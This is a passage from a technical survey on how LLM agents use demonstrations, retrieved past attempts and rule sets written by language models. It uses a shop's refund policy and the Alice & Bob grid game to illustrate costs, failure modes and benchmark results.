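That comparison simultaneously changes where the demonstrations come from, how they are chosen and how many are shown. The intermediate rows help to separate these effects. Moving from a random trajectory to the most similar one accounts for 13.6 of the 20.8 points in reliability, so relevance matters a great deal. The case for set selection is weaker, because its advantage in robustness over separate ranking (53.6% to 50.0%) comes to two of the 56 scenarios.

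Demonstrations also helped on 417 harder tasks involving apps that never appear in the pool. The agent solved 38.7% of these with two selected trajectories and 33.6% with the fixed one. Demonstrations probably help on AppWorld partly because they save exploration. The agent can look up every function in the documentation, and it is prompted to skip the lookup when an example already shows the function. The shop's agent cannot look up the returns policy if its prompt contains demonstrations but not the policy.

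### The cost of rereading

An agent rereads its prompt at every step, so it pays for a demonstration many times over. Let the instructions take $P$ tokens and each of $k$ demonstrations $D$ tokens, and let each step add $s$ tokens to the record. Over $N$ steps the agent reads

$$C = N(P + kD) + s\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The first term covers the instructions and demonstrations, which the agent reads $N$ times. The second covers its own earlier steps, since step $t$ involves rereading the $t-1$ steps before it.

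Gupta and colleagues put the cost of each added trajectory at roughly 100,000 tokens per task. At about 12 steps, that implies a trajectory of some 8,000 tokens. Suppose further that the instructions take 2,000 tokens, that each step adds 1,000, and that the step counts are close to those measured on AppWorld:

| Demonstrations | Steps | Instructions and demonstrations | Earlier steps | Total tokens read |
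|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 44,000 | 231,000 | 275,000 |
| 1 | 13 | 130,000 | 78,000 | 208,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 216,000 | 66,000 | 282,000 |

Here the first demonstration saves nine steps, enough to offset the text it adds. The second saves only one step and raises the total number of input tokens by 36%, close to the 40% increase in cost that Gupta and colleagues measured. At $10 per million input tokens, the second demonstration would add $0.74 per task, before any discount for cached text. The saving from the first demonstration depends on how much text each step produces. If each step added only 500 tokens, the agent would read 169,000 tokens with one demonstration and 159,500 with none.

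The second term of the formula makes long, failing runs especially expensive. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot, resending the growing record with every call. Failed attempts took about twice as many calls as successful ones (55.9 against 27.4) but about three times as many tokens (5.45 million against 1.84 million). A demonstration that prevents such failures could therefore save money even if it is long.

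Snippets use fewer tokens than whole trajectories. After each thought, Gupta and colleagues' program searches the pool for similar thoughts and adds up to two snippets to the end of the prompt. Each contains the matching step and the one after it. The program removes them after one step. If each pair of snippets takes 2,000 tokens, 12 steps use 24,000 tokens, compared with 96,000 for a whole trajectory.

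Snippets generally improved results at little cost, though less than trajectories did. The researchers recommend using as many trajectories as possible and then adding a few snippets, but their results give little support for adding the snippets. When the prompt already contained two set-selected trajectories, snippets left the score on the 168 tasks at 65.8% and lowered the score on the harder tasks from 38.7% to 38.2%. Snippets look more useful to a company that can afford only one trajectory.

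### Retrieval at each step

Searching by thought goes back to TRAD. Zhou and colleagues argued that a whole trajectory contains a few relevant steps among many irrelevant ones, and that two tasks with similar descriptions may need different solutions. Their agent first wrote a thought about its current situation. The program then searched other trajectories for steps with similar thoughts and added the neighbouring steps, each labelled with its position relative to the match. These neighbouring steps could help the agent recover when its own thought was wrong.

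On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-4 completed 96.8% of 134 tasks with this method and 93.8% with whole trajectories, a difference of about four tasks. On Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, GPT-3.5 chose the right action in 28.0% of steps with the neighbours and 24.5% without them. It completed only about 2% of whole tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

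Past trajectories can also determine what else goes into the prompt. *TRACER* (2026) uses them to select which tools to list at each step of a customer-service task. Agents succeeded as often as they did with the full list of tools, but used 61% fewer prompt tokens per step.

### Training a model to use past attempts

The agents described so far received demonstrations but were not trained to use them. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested whether such training helps. They retrieved whole trajectories by embedding similarity and placed them in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. The trajectories came from scripted programs and included some failures, which the prompt listed separately.

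The gains were large even without training. Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, solved 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks with no trajectories and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, its score rose from 10.4% to 33.6%. Retrieving again at every step had mixed effects. On ALFWorld's harder task types, with four trajectories from the full pool, it lowered success from 65.0% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest this is because the agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt after the examples that guided them have been removed. Changing the start of the prompt also prevents the program from reusing cached computation. Putting snippets at the end avoids this problem.

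For training, the researchers divided each benchmark into easy and hard task types and fine-tuned models on the easy ones only. Some models trained on the tasks alone, and others had two retrieved trajectories in every training prompt. Ministral's results on the hard types were:

| Fine-tuning | Trajectories in the test prompt | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | two | 47.5% | 18.8% |
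| On tasks alone | none | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| On tasks alone | two | 67.2% | 28.1% |
| On tasks with trajectories | two | 88.5% | 42.2% |

Training with trajectories seems to have taught the model how to use an example as well as how to do the easy tasks. Three of the four models tested showed the same pattern on both benchmarks. The fourth, Gemma 3-4B, gained on ALFWorld but not on ScienceWorld's hard tasks.

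The model had not been trained on these tasks, but its prompt still contained solved tasks of the same hard types. A further experiment, with three runs per task, varied the examples available to the model trained with trajectories. It scored 91.8% on ALFWorld with the full pool of hard examples, 41.5% with only easy examples and 30.6% with none. A pool of just fifteen trajectories, five for each hard type, gave 83.6%. The shop could probably collect five good cases about refurbished goods, and these would be much more useful for such requests than a thousand ordinary refunds.

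The same model could also learn from its own failures. It first attempted each hard ALFWorld task without retrieved examples and failed every time. When it could retrieve from a pool of those failed attempts, it solved 60.7% of the tasks on a second try. The model trained on tasks alone solved 31.1% with or without the failed attempts. On ScienceWorld, failed attempts gave almost no benefit, raising the share of tasks solved from 3.1% with an empty pool to 4.7%.

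### How a demonstration misleads

The headphones demonstration can go wrong in several ways, even though every step in it is correct. The item was refurbished and in working order, cost $80, came back after nine days and earned store credit. Now consider three new requests:

- A customer returns new headphones, also after nine days and also worth $80. The request looks almost identical, but the policy grants a full refund. An agent that follows the example gives store credit.
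- A customer returns a working refurbished laptop worth $400. Store credit is right this time, but the agent might copy the amount of $80.
- A customer returns a faulty refurbished laptop. The demonstration includes the question about faults, but not what the agent should have done if the answer had been yes.

A second demonstration could fix the first error. If new headphones with the same price and delay got a full refund, their condition would be the only recorded difference that could explain the outcome. Another ordinary refund, for a $30 cable after three days, would leave price and timing as possible explanations. The faulty laptop would still need its own demonstration.

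Zhou and colleagues describe a misleading match. An agent had to look up pollution in New York City on a website with a text box. Two of the three trajectories it retrieved involved New York, but in those the user had clicked a link or button, and the agent failed to type the city's name. When the example steps were chosen by thought instead, it typed the name correctly, even though its own thought was wrong.

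Outdated details cause similar errors in longer tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, made 2,391 new tasks from solved web and app tasks by keeping the procedure and changing names, files, dates or other details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 51.6% of the new tasks when it received a complete past trajectory. It solved 62.3%, using 48.9% fewer tokens, when a model first turned the same trajectory into a short note for the new task. The note gave the procedure, the values to look up afresh, the conditions for using it and a final check. Retrieval rarely caused the failures, since the search chose a reusable trajectory for 94.8% of the tasks. The tasks favour the note, because the researchers built them around changed details.

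A demonstration can also contain a requirement without identifying it as one. Yao and colleagues told their robot agent to put every bowl into a dishwasher and gave it an annotated demonstration whose last picture shows the door closed. In seven of 20 attempts, the agent declared success with the door open. It succeeded once, in the only attempt where it stated that it would close the door after loading.

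Following an example may even make an agent less attentive to the results of its actions. *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents video demonstrations of simple games. In some navigation games, agents with a video more often mistook a failed move for a successful one, while those without a video more reliably noticed the failure and changed course.

### Whether stronger models still gain

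Results from late 2026 show that a demonstration can still help current models a great deal, but not on every task. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on two robot tasks, with and without a demonstration. On a task that needs both arms, the demonstration raised successes from 1 to 13 out of 20 by showing the agent how to divide the work between the arms. On a gear-fitting task, the agent succeeded 3 times out of 20 either way. With the demonstration it brought the gear to the right place, but it still could not make the final fit.

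Fan and colleagues tested four recent models with and without videos. With videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash improved from 44.8 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, and Seed-2.0-Lite from 29.9 to 37.0. Qwen3.5 gained 1.8 points, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 1.6. The videos made almost no difference when the prompt also contained detailed written rules. In a separate analysis, Seed-2.1-Pro, the best of 19 models, successfully applied the rules shown in the videos in 77.3% of cases, but the strategies in only 31.7%. Agents seem to learn which moves a game allows more easily from an example than when to make them.

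Examples also help strong models on non-agent tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra reached over 80% accuracy on a pattern-completion test with 32 examples. The model ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason before they act.

Small models do not always gain more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave three models of about eight billion parameters three random successful trajectories each on AppWorld. The models' scores rose by only 1.4 to 2.0 points, within the normal variation between runs. Random selection cannot fully explain this, since a single random trajectory had raised GPT-4o's score by almost 24 points. Length may be part of the reason, as Ferraz and colleagues' small models gained far more from trajectories that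 added only about 1,400 tokens each, far shorter than a typical AppWorld run.

*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) reports that the benefit of showing agents what their tools return depends on what the model already knows about those tools, and that interference from the added text may outweigh a small benefit. For the shop, a demonstration of a refurbished return should therefore help more than one of an ordinary refund.

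## How language models write rule sets

An agent given the headphones demonstration has to work out which facts decided the outcome. With a rule set, a language model does this beforehand. This model, the writer, reads the source and lists the conditions. The list then goes into the acting model's prompt, and the same model can be both writer and acting model.

### Stated and unstated rules

Page 31 of the shop's returns policy states the rule on refurbished items. A language model that rewrites this rule has to preserve its conditions and its exception for faulty goods, and anyone can check the result against the page. Now suppose the shop never wrote a policy and has only a thousand refund requests that experienced staff decided. These records don't state the rule, so the model has to infer it from the outcomes, and the only way to check it is to test it on further cases.

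*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates skills derived from documents and similar material from skills derived from an agent's own past runs. A model writing rules from a document that states them typically errs by dropping or misreading a condition. If it has to work the rules out from past runs, it can also infer a condition that never existed, such as a price limit, because the refurbished items in the records happened to be cheap.

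Many companies are in between, with a written policy that leaves things out. *PolicyBank* (2026) has an agent refine its understanding of such a policy from corrective feedback on its tasks. The paper distinguishes gaps in the policy from execution failures, in which the agent breaks a rule the policy states. If the refund agent had page 31 in its prompt and still paid $400 to the card, that was an execution failure, and there was no missing rule to add.

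The main procedures for writing rules differ in how a rule enters the set and what, if anything, tests it:

| Procedure | What the writer reads | When a rule enters the set | What tests the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass summary | a document | as soon as the writer lists it | nothing, unless the designer adds a check |
| Propose and count | questions with known answers | after it recurs and accompanies enough right answers | accuracy on the training examples |
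| Contrast | attempts with high and low scores | as soon as the writer states it | the scores of the next attempts |
| Edited list | failed and successful attempts, plus the current list | as soon as the writer adds it | the writer's later votes |
| Packaged skill | any source | when someone saves the skill file | only the file's format |

### One-pass summary

In the simplest procedure, a writing model reads a document once with an instruction to list its rules, and every rule it lists goes to the acting model. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes a typical prompt for this, which runs once over a policy for customer-service agents. The prompt instructs the writing model to extract all the rules, state each in one sentence and split any passage that contains several. The model also labels each rule "hard" if breaking it would make the task fail or violate the policy,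 or "soft" if it can be overridden, and notes the rule's scope, such as basic-economy tickets.

The instruction to split could separate the store-credit rule on page 31 from its exception for faulty goods, much as cutting the page into chunks could.

Designers can add checks against the source. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which extracts rules in order to find violations in agents' records, instructs the model to take only rules that the text states directly and to return an empty set if there are none. This discourages invented rules but does not prevent omissions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) requires the model to follow a fixed grammar, so a program can compile every complete output, and stores each rule with the sentence it came from. The grammar did not make the model more accurate, and the remaining errors were misreadings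 of the text. In a second pass, a model compared the names and conditions in each rule with the original sentence. It caught 26 of 31 errors when it was the same model that had written the rules, and 24 when it came from another model family.

Such a comparison could catch a rule that mentions refurbished goods but omits the exception for faulty ones. If the writer skipped page 31 altogether, the comparison would miss this, because there would be no rule to compare. To find such omissions, a program has to start from the document and look for passages that no rule covers, as Sun and colleagues' extraction method does.

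Even a careful writer may have no way to express a rule. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts policy documents into rules a program can run, warns that ambiguous language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and that a compact rule format may not capture limits involving time. The shop's 30-day limit is one example. None of these checks measures outcomes, and a rule can match its source exactly without changing how the agent handles a refund.

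### Propose and count

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, introduced a procedure called Hypotheses-to-Theories that accepts rules by their record. It needs training questions with known answers and two thresholds, a minimum number of uses $k$ and a minimum success rate $p$:

1. The model answers each training question step by step, and states every rule it uses along the way.
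2. A program extracts the rules from the answer and adds one to each rule's count of uses, $n_r$. If the final answer is right, it also adds one to the rule's count of successes, $c_r$.
3. After the last question, the program builds the library
$$\mathcal{L} = \{\, r \mid n_r \geq k \ \text{ and } \ c_r / n_r \geq p \,\}$$
4. At test time the library goes at the start of the prompt, and worked examples show the model how to look up a rule in it.

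Suppose the shop without a written policy tries this on 100 old refund requests, with $k = 3$ and $p = 0.7$. The model predicts what the staff decided and states one rule each time. The counts, which are invented, come out as follows:

| Proposed rule | Uses | Right answers | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund any item returned within 30 days | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | kept |
| Give store credit for a refurbished item that works | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | kept |
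| Give store credit for any item under $100 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | dropped |
| Let the customer choose if a refurbished item is faulty | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | dropped |

Counting removes the false rule about cheap items. It also removes a correct rule about faulty refurbished goods, which came up only twice, and keeps the general refund rule even if all eight of its failures involved refurbished items. Lowering $k$ to 2 would keep the rule about faulty goods, along with any false rule that had been right twice by luck. Raising $p$ to 0.95 would remove the general rule, but the library would then have no rule for ordinary refunds unless the model had also proposed a narrower version.

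The example is simpler than most tasks because each answer uses only one rule. When an answer uses several rules, a mistake in one lowers the measured success rate of the others, even if they are correct. If a correct rule always appears with two other steps, each of which the model independently gets right 80% of the time, its success rate will be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the shop's threshold would exclude it. That may be why Zhu and colleagues tried values of $p$ as low as 0.1 and chose among them by accuracy on separate validation questions.

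Their 2023 results covered two kinds of multi-step question. One asked how two people in a family tree were related, and the other asked for sums in base 16, 11 or 9, where rules such as 5 + A = F replace familiar decimal ones. All rows in this table used the same style of step-by-step prompting:

| Acting model | Rules in the prompt | Family relations | Sums in other bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 50.6% | 57.4% |
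| GPT-4 | its own | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | its own, with random conclusions | 9.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | its own | 37.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | written by GPT-4 | 48.4% | 23.7% |

The rows with random conclusions show that the content of the rules mattered, since GPT-4 did far worse with false rules than with none. The GPT-3.5 rows help to separate faults in writing rules from faults in using them. On family relations, GPT-3.5 gained another 10.8 points when GPT-4 wrote the rules, so the quality of its own rules had limited its accuracy. On the sums, better rules made no difference, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5's tendency to fall back on decimal arithmetic. GPT-3.5 needed more help to apply the better rules there. When a different prompt broke each sum into smaller questions, GPT-4's rules raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 20.5% to 32.2%,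 while GPT-3.5's own rules raised it only to 22.1%.

The procedure works only if the model sometimes succeeds without the rules. Zhu and colleagues put the minimum at about 20% accuracy on the training questions. They also limited the library to 500 rules so that it would fit in the prompt, and excluded tasks that require planning. In a refund conversation, which involves many decisions before one final outcome, it would be harder to tell which rule led to a good result.

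Later methods test each rule separately. In *RLIE* (2025), a judge model applies every candidate to every training example on its own and records $z_{ij} = +1$ or $-1$ for the two possible answers, or 0 if rule $j$ does not apply to example $i$. The rule's coverage is the share of the $N$ examples to which it applies:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[z_{ij} \neq 0]$$

Rules that apply to too few examples are removed. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then gives each remaining rule a weight, and the language model that writes the rules proposes improvements after seeing examples that the set handles poorly. Recording "does not apply" separately is useful for exceptions, because the rule on refurbished goods should not be penalised for giving no answer for a new cable.

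*RuleChef* (2026) shows the language model the success rate of each existing rule and tells it to keep the good ones and repair or replace the rest. Its prompt also forbids rules that merely list strings from the training examples. CLIPPER, the method in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), uses boosting, which adds rules in rounds that concentrate on what earlier rules got wrong. It can also query how many examples a draft rule covers. CLIPPER had a lower error rate than RuleChef in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 29.7 percentage points with those queries and 27.8 without them, so the queries explain little of the gap. CLIPPER was only slightly more accurate than SLIPPER, a boosting method in which a conventional search program builds the rules. On the largest training sets, their error rates were 22.5% and 23.4% respectively.

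Giving the model more examples, or asking it for more rules, may not help. CLIPPER's error rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points when the prompt held 200 or 400 examples instead of 100. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) had a model write rules about startup founders as short pieces of code and tested each one. When the researchers requested 30 rules at a time, 63% passed, compared with 40% when they requested 50, so the number of usable rules rose only from about 19 to about 20.

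### Contrast between good and bad attempts

Counting requires a known answer for each question. A game or a robot task may provide only a score, called a reward, at the end of each attempt, or episode. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, infer rules from the difference between high and low scores:

1. The agent completes a number of episodes.
2. A program picks out those with the highest and lowest rewards and shows both groups to a language model, which states the rule to follow for a high reward.
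3. The rule influences how the agent acts and learns in the next episodes, and the cycle repeats.

The agent uses each new rule without testing it first. If the rule is bad, the next episodes should score poorly and give the writer better material. Like CompSkill, the method needs a contrast to learn from, so the first cycle cannot begin until two episodes have clearly different rewards. The shop would need at least one refurbished return that the agent handled correctly and one that it got wrong.

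In several of the tasks the agent was not a language model. It learned by trial and error and kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that would follow from action $a$ in situation $s$. In simplified form, the rule entered its choice of action as an extra term:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the action after reading the rule, and $\lambda$ sets the rule's influence. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, the value for one of the games, and after reading the rule the model assigns 0.9 to "south" and 0.1 to "east". The extra term then favours south by 0.25 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 0.55. The agent will still go east if it has learned from experience that east is worth at least that much more, so a mistaken rule can slow the agent's learning but does not permanently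 control its actions.

One task was a maze in which some cells were coloured. Red meant that the best move was south, and blue meant north and then east. When Llama 2 70B wrote the rules, the final set included the meaning of red in every trial and the meaning of blue in 60% of them. The rules did not help the agent learn its first maze faster, but in a new maze with the same colour code it learned faster than agents without them. When the language model chose every move itself using the same final rules, it never reached the goal within the time limit. The colour rules did not cover the route through the uncoloured cells, which the other agent had learned by trial. Fifty students also tried a maze, and those given one of the rules needed fewer steps than those given a map of a similar maze or no help.

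Srivastava and colleagues also tried showing the rule-writing model only the high-reward episodes. In a task that involved describing photographs of birds, the model then wrote rules about incidental features, such as mentioning what the bird was doing, although the reward depended on colour, background or species. When the reward depended on background, the average score fell from 2.30 to 1.78, compared with 1.27 for descriptions written without any rule. The drops for colour and species were smaller than the margins of error.

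*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes a later variant of this cycle that updates the model's weights as well as its rules. The agent, a small Qwen3 model, started each game without knowing how it worked. After its episodes, it regularly rewrote its notes on the game's rules and on strategy. In Minesweeper, its success rate peaked at 54%, against 26% for a model that was given the true rules. The comparison model had no training and no strategy notes, so this gap doesn't show that the discovered rules were better than the true ones. The discovered rules did contribute, however, because when the step that inferred them was removed, the agent's success rate stayed low throughout training.

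### An edited list

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, keep a single list of rules, which they call insights, and have the writer revise it as it reads more attempts:

1. The agent tries each training task up to a fixed number of times. After a failure, it writes a note on what went wrong and tries again.
2. The writer reads the current list together with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a group of successes at different tasks.
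3. It can add a rule, edit one, vote for one or vote against one, with at most four such operations per reading.
4. A new rule starts with a score of two. An edit or a vote in favour adds one, a vote against subtracts one, and the program deletes any rule whose score reaches zero.
5. At test time, the acting model receives the whole list and the successful attempts at the most similar tasks.

The scores resemble those in Hypotheses-to-Theories, but they count how often the writer agreed with a rule, and nobody compares results with and without it. In the shop example, "Refund every return within 30 days" would start with a score of two. Nine readings about ordinary refunds, each with a vote in favour, would raise it to eleven. Suppose the writer then sees a mishandled return of a refurbished laptop next to one that the agent handled correctly. Voting against the rule would lower its score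 to ten but leave the prompt unchanged, whereas editing the rule to include the exception would raise the score to twelve and solve the problem.

So the rule will include the exception only if the model edits it, and ExpeL's prompt does little to encourage such an edit. The prompt suggests editing a rule that "is not general enough or can be enhanced", and it calls for rules that are concise and generally applicable. A model that follows these instructions closely might well leave the exception out to keep the rule short.

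In the original experiments, GPT-4 wrote the rules and GPT-3.5 performed the tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia, the agent answered 28% of questions correctly without help, 31% with retrieved attempts, 36% with rules and 39% with both. Retrieved attempts helped more than rules on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded on 40% of tasks without help, 50% with rules, 55% with attempts and 59% with both. Zhao and colleagues think that general guidance suits the analysis of search results, while the household tasks depend on exact sequences of actions.

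The agent scored 39% on HotpotQA with rules written by GPT-4, but 32% with rules written by GPT-3.5. It also scored 32% with rules that the researchers wrote by hand after studying its mistakes. Showing GPT-4 the agent's notes on its own failures lowered the score to 29%, possibly because some of the notes were wrong.

Newer acting models gained less when Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) re-tested ExpeL with three of them in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*. GPT-4o improved from 76.1% to 79.9% on ALFWorld, a gain of about five tasks, but its average score on a simulated shopping site fell from 61.3 to 57.7. On ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 27.6% to 41.0%, while Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, dropped from 9.0% to 4.5%. The rules seem to have helped most when the model had room to improve and could follow them, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

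Two later methods change how the list develops. *H²R* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same four operations but maintains separate lists for planning a task and for carrying out its individual steps. An agent that has to cool a lettuce and put it on the countertop can then retrieve what it learned about countertops from an earlier task without also retrieving advice on cleaning pans.

*RIMRULE* addresses a different weakness, which is that a list edited one episode at a time depends on the order of the episodes. Its writer drafts rules from each failure independently. A selection step then looks for a compact library under the principle of minimum description length, which in general favours the rule set $R$ with the smallest value of

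$$L(R) + L(D \mid R)$$

where $L(R)$ is the length of the rules and $L(D \mid R)$ is the length of the description that the data $D$ still needs once the rules are known. A rule has to save more than it costs. "Refund returns within 30 days" does so easily, because it accounts for most of the shop's cases. The exception for faulty refurbished goods accounts for only two in a hundred, so a selector that measures only length might discard it, even though it is correct.

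### Packaged skills

A skill can hold rules from any of these procedures. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least one file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a description, and the instructions follow in a section called the body. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

The agent reads a skill in stages, an approach usually called progressive disclosure. According to Anthropic, the names and descriptions of all installed skills enter the agent's system prompt when it starts. If a description fits the task, the agent opens that skill's body, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) gives typical sizes of about 100 tokens for the name and description and up to 5,000 for the body. An agent with 50 skills would therefore start with about 5,000 tokens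 and add up to 5,000 more when it opens a body, whereas loading every body could take 250,000. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that loading skills on demand also made agents more reliable and better at finding the right skill, but slower, because opening a skill requires further calls to the model.

The format guarantees very little about the content. A program can check that a name has at most 64 characters and a description at most 1,024, but a file that tells the agent to refund every return would pass as easily as one that includes page 31. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) builds its skills from the structure of the source document, partly so that a model writes less of them.

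The description also needs careful writing, because it determines whether the agent ever reads the body. If the shop stored its rule in a skill with the description "Use for returns of refurbished items", the agent would have no reason to open the skill until it had looked up the laptop order, and by then it might have promised the customer a refund. With "Use for any return or refund request", the agent would read the rule in time, but it would also load the body even when a customer is only returning a cable.

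## The Alice and Bob experiment: retrieval, demonstrations and rules in one game

Researchers have mostly tested these rule-writing procedures on different tasks, so the results are hard to compare with one another or with those for retrieval and demonstrations. *RuAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three forms of knowledge in one game. Agents never won when given demonstrations, examples found by retrieval, or rules summarised by a language model. They won 70% of their games with rules found by a search program and 90% with hand-written rules. The researchers suggest that summarised rules may lack the knowledge an agent needs.

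### The game

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed the Alice & Bob game in *STAS* to study how a team learns when its reward arrives only at the end. Alice and Bob start in locked rooms and cannot communicate. Each has to reach a key that opens the other's door before they can go to the treasure. One established learning method, COMA, never reached the treasure. The method proposed in *STAS* reached it in 90% of games after 30,000 practice games.

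In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the grid measures 13 by 9 blocks, coloured blocks serve as keys, and there is also a lever. Their map and rules imply this solution:

1. Bob steps on the purple block, which opens a door.
2. Alice steps on the yellow block, which opens another door.
3. Bob steps on the sky-blue block and stays there. This is the lever, and it removes certain walls only while someone stands on it.
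4. Alice walks to the treasure.

At each step an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still. It sees the eight blocks around it, its own and its teammate's position relative to the treasure, and which special blocks they have visited. Reaching the treasure earns the team 100 points. Bumping into an ordinary wall loses 0.1 points, and bumping into a removable one loses 10. The game lasts at most 50 steps.

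The standard prompt explains the goal, the moves and how to get around obstacles, but not what the coloured blocks do. The agent lacks this domain knowledge, and without it the obvious plan fails. In one published example, Bob is in the same row as the treasure, five blocks to its left. Without rules, the model moves Bob right, towards the treasure. With the searched rules, it moves him left onto the sky-blue block to wait for Alice.

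### The recorded games and the methods

The knowledge came from 1,000 recorded games. A hand-written program played them, following the best strategy with probability 0.7 and moving at random otherwise. In the refund example, this would be a shop with no written policy and a thousand old cases, some of them decided at random.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to play both Alice and Bob, and compared these additions to its prompt:

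- three good demonstrations
- two good and two bad demonstrations
- retrieved examples, meaning recorded time steps with similar observations, along with the actions taken
- rules from Hypotheses-to-Theories, the propose-and-count procedure
- rules from an offline version of the contrast procedure by Srivastava and colleagues
- rules from their own search method, RuAG
- rules written by hand

They also trained two programs that use no language model. Behaviour cloning learns to imitate the recorded moves. Offline tabular Q-learning uses the records to estimate how much reward each move leads to in each situation.

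### Results

Each method played 30 games:

| Method | Win rate | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, nothing added | 0 | −0.08 | 50.0 |
| Good demonstrations | 0 | −0.71 | 50.0 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 0 | −0.83 | 50.0 |
| Retrieved time steps | 0 | −0.14 | 50.0 |
| Rules from propose and count | 0 | −0.26 | 50.0 |
| Rules from contrast, offline | 0 | −0.15 | 50.0 |
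| Searched rules (RuAG) | 0.70 | 69.45 | 33.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.90 | 89.87 | 32.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.56 | 54.67 | 32.5 |
| Offline tabular Q-learning | 0.63 | 59.51 | 32.6 |
| Random moves | 0 | −2.20 | 50.0 |

The published table labels the win rates as percentages, but the values are fractions. A win is worth 100 points, so the agent must have won about 70% of its games to average a reward of 69.45. The caption also calls the margins beside the rewards standard errors, but they match standard deviations. A 100-point prize won 70% of the time has a standard deviation of 100 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 46, and the published margin is 46.1.

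In whole games, the searched rules won 21 of 30, the hand-written rules 27, behaviour cloning 17 and Q-learning 19. The gap between 21 wins and none is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between 21 and 17, 19 or 27 could be. The experiment therefore does not show that searched rules beat ordinary training on the same records.

### How RuAG finds its rules

RuAG assigns the reading of the records to an ordinary program. The language model only helps to set up the search and, later, acts on the rules. The method has five steps:

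1. The language model proposes targets, which are events worth predicting. Winning is one. For this game it added Alice or Bob standing on a yellow, purple or sky-blue block, and the team losing 10 points.
2. The candidate conditions come from the recorded observations and actions, such as "Alice's right block is yellow" or "Bob moves right". The language model can remove those that could not plausibly matter.
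3. For each target, a program combines conditions into rules and scores each rule on the recorded games.
4. The program discards rules that score badly or cover too few cases. If one rule's conditions are a subset of another's, it keeps whichever has the higher score.
5. The surviving rules become English sentences in the acting model's prompt.

The main score is precision, which is how often the target follows when a rule's conditions are met. Suppose the shop's records include ten refurbished returns, eight working and two faulty, and staff gave store credit only for the working ones. The rule "if refurbished, then store credit" has a precision of 8/10. Adding the condition "and it works" raises it to 8/8. Under the settings listed for the game, the score also includes recall, the share of all occurrences of the target that the rule covers. As with propose and count, step 4 could discard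 a correct rule about the two faulty items.

With dozens of possible conditions and up to ten per rule, the program cannot try every combination. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising branches more often than others. Each point in the tree is a partly built rule, and each branch adds one condition. To decide which condition $j$ to add next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

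$$\mathrm{UCT}_j = \bar{X}_j + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N_C}{N_j}}$$

Here $\bar{X}_j$ is the average score of the rules tried through that branch, $N_j$ is the number of times the program has tried the branch, $N_C$ is the number of times it has visited the point above the branch, and $C$ is a constant. The first term is larger for conditions that have worked well, and the second is larger for those the program has rarely tried.

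Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and the program has visited a partial rule 45 times. It has tried one condition 40 times, with an average score of 0.9, and another five times, with an average of 0.6. Their values are 0.9 + 0.22 = 1.12 and 0.6 + 0.62 = 1.22, so the program tries the second condition next. It then completes the rule with random further conditions, scores the result and updates the averages along the branch. In the game, the program ran 500 such trials and stopped extending a rule once its precision reached 1 or it had ten conditions.

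*Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025) applies the same kind of search to grading text. One version drops rare rules, keeps the five with the highest average reward and adds one of them, chosen at random, to the grading prompt.

### What the searched rules contain

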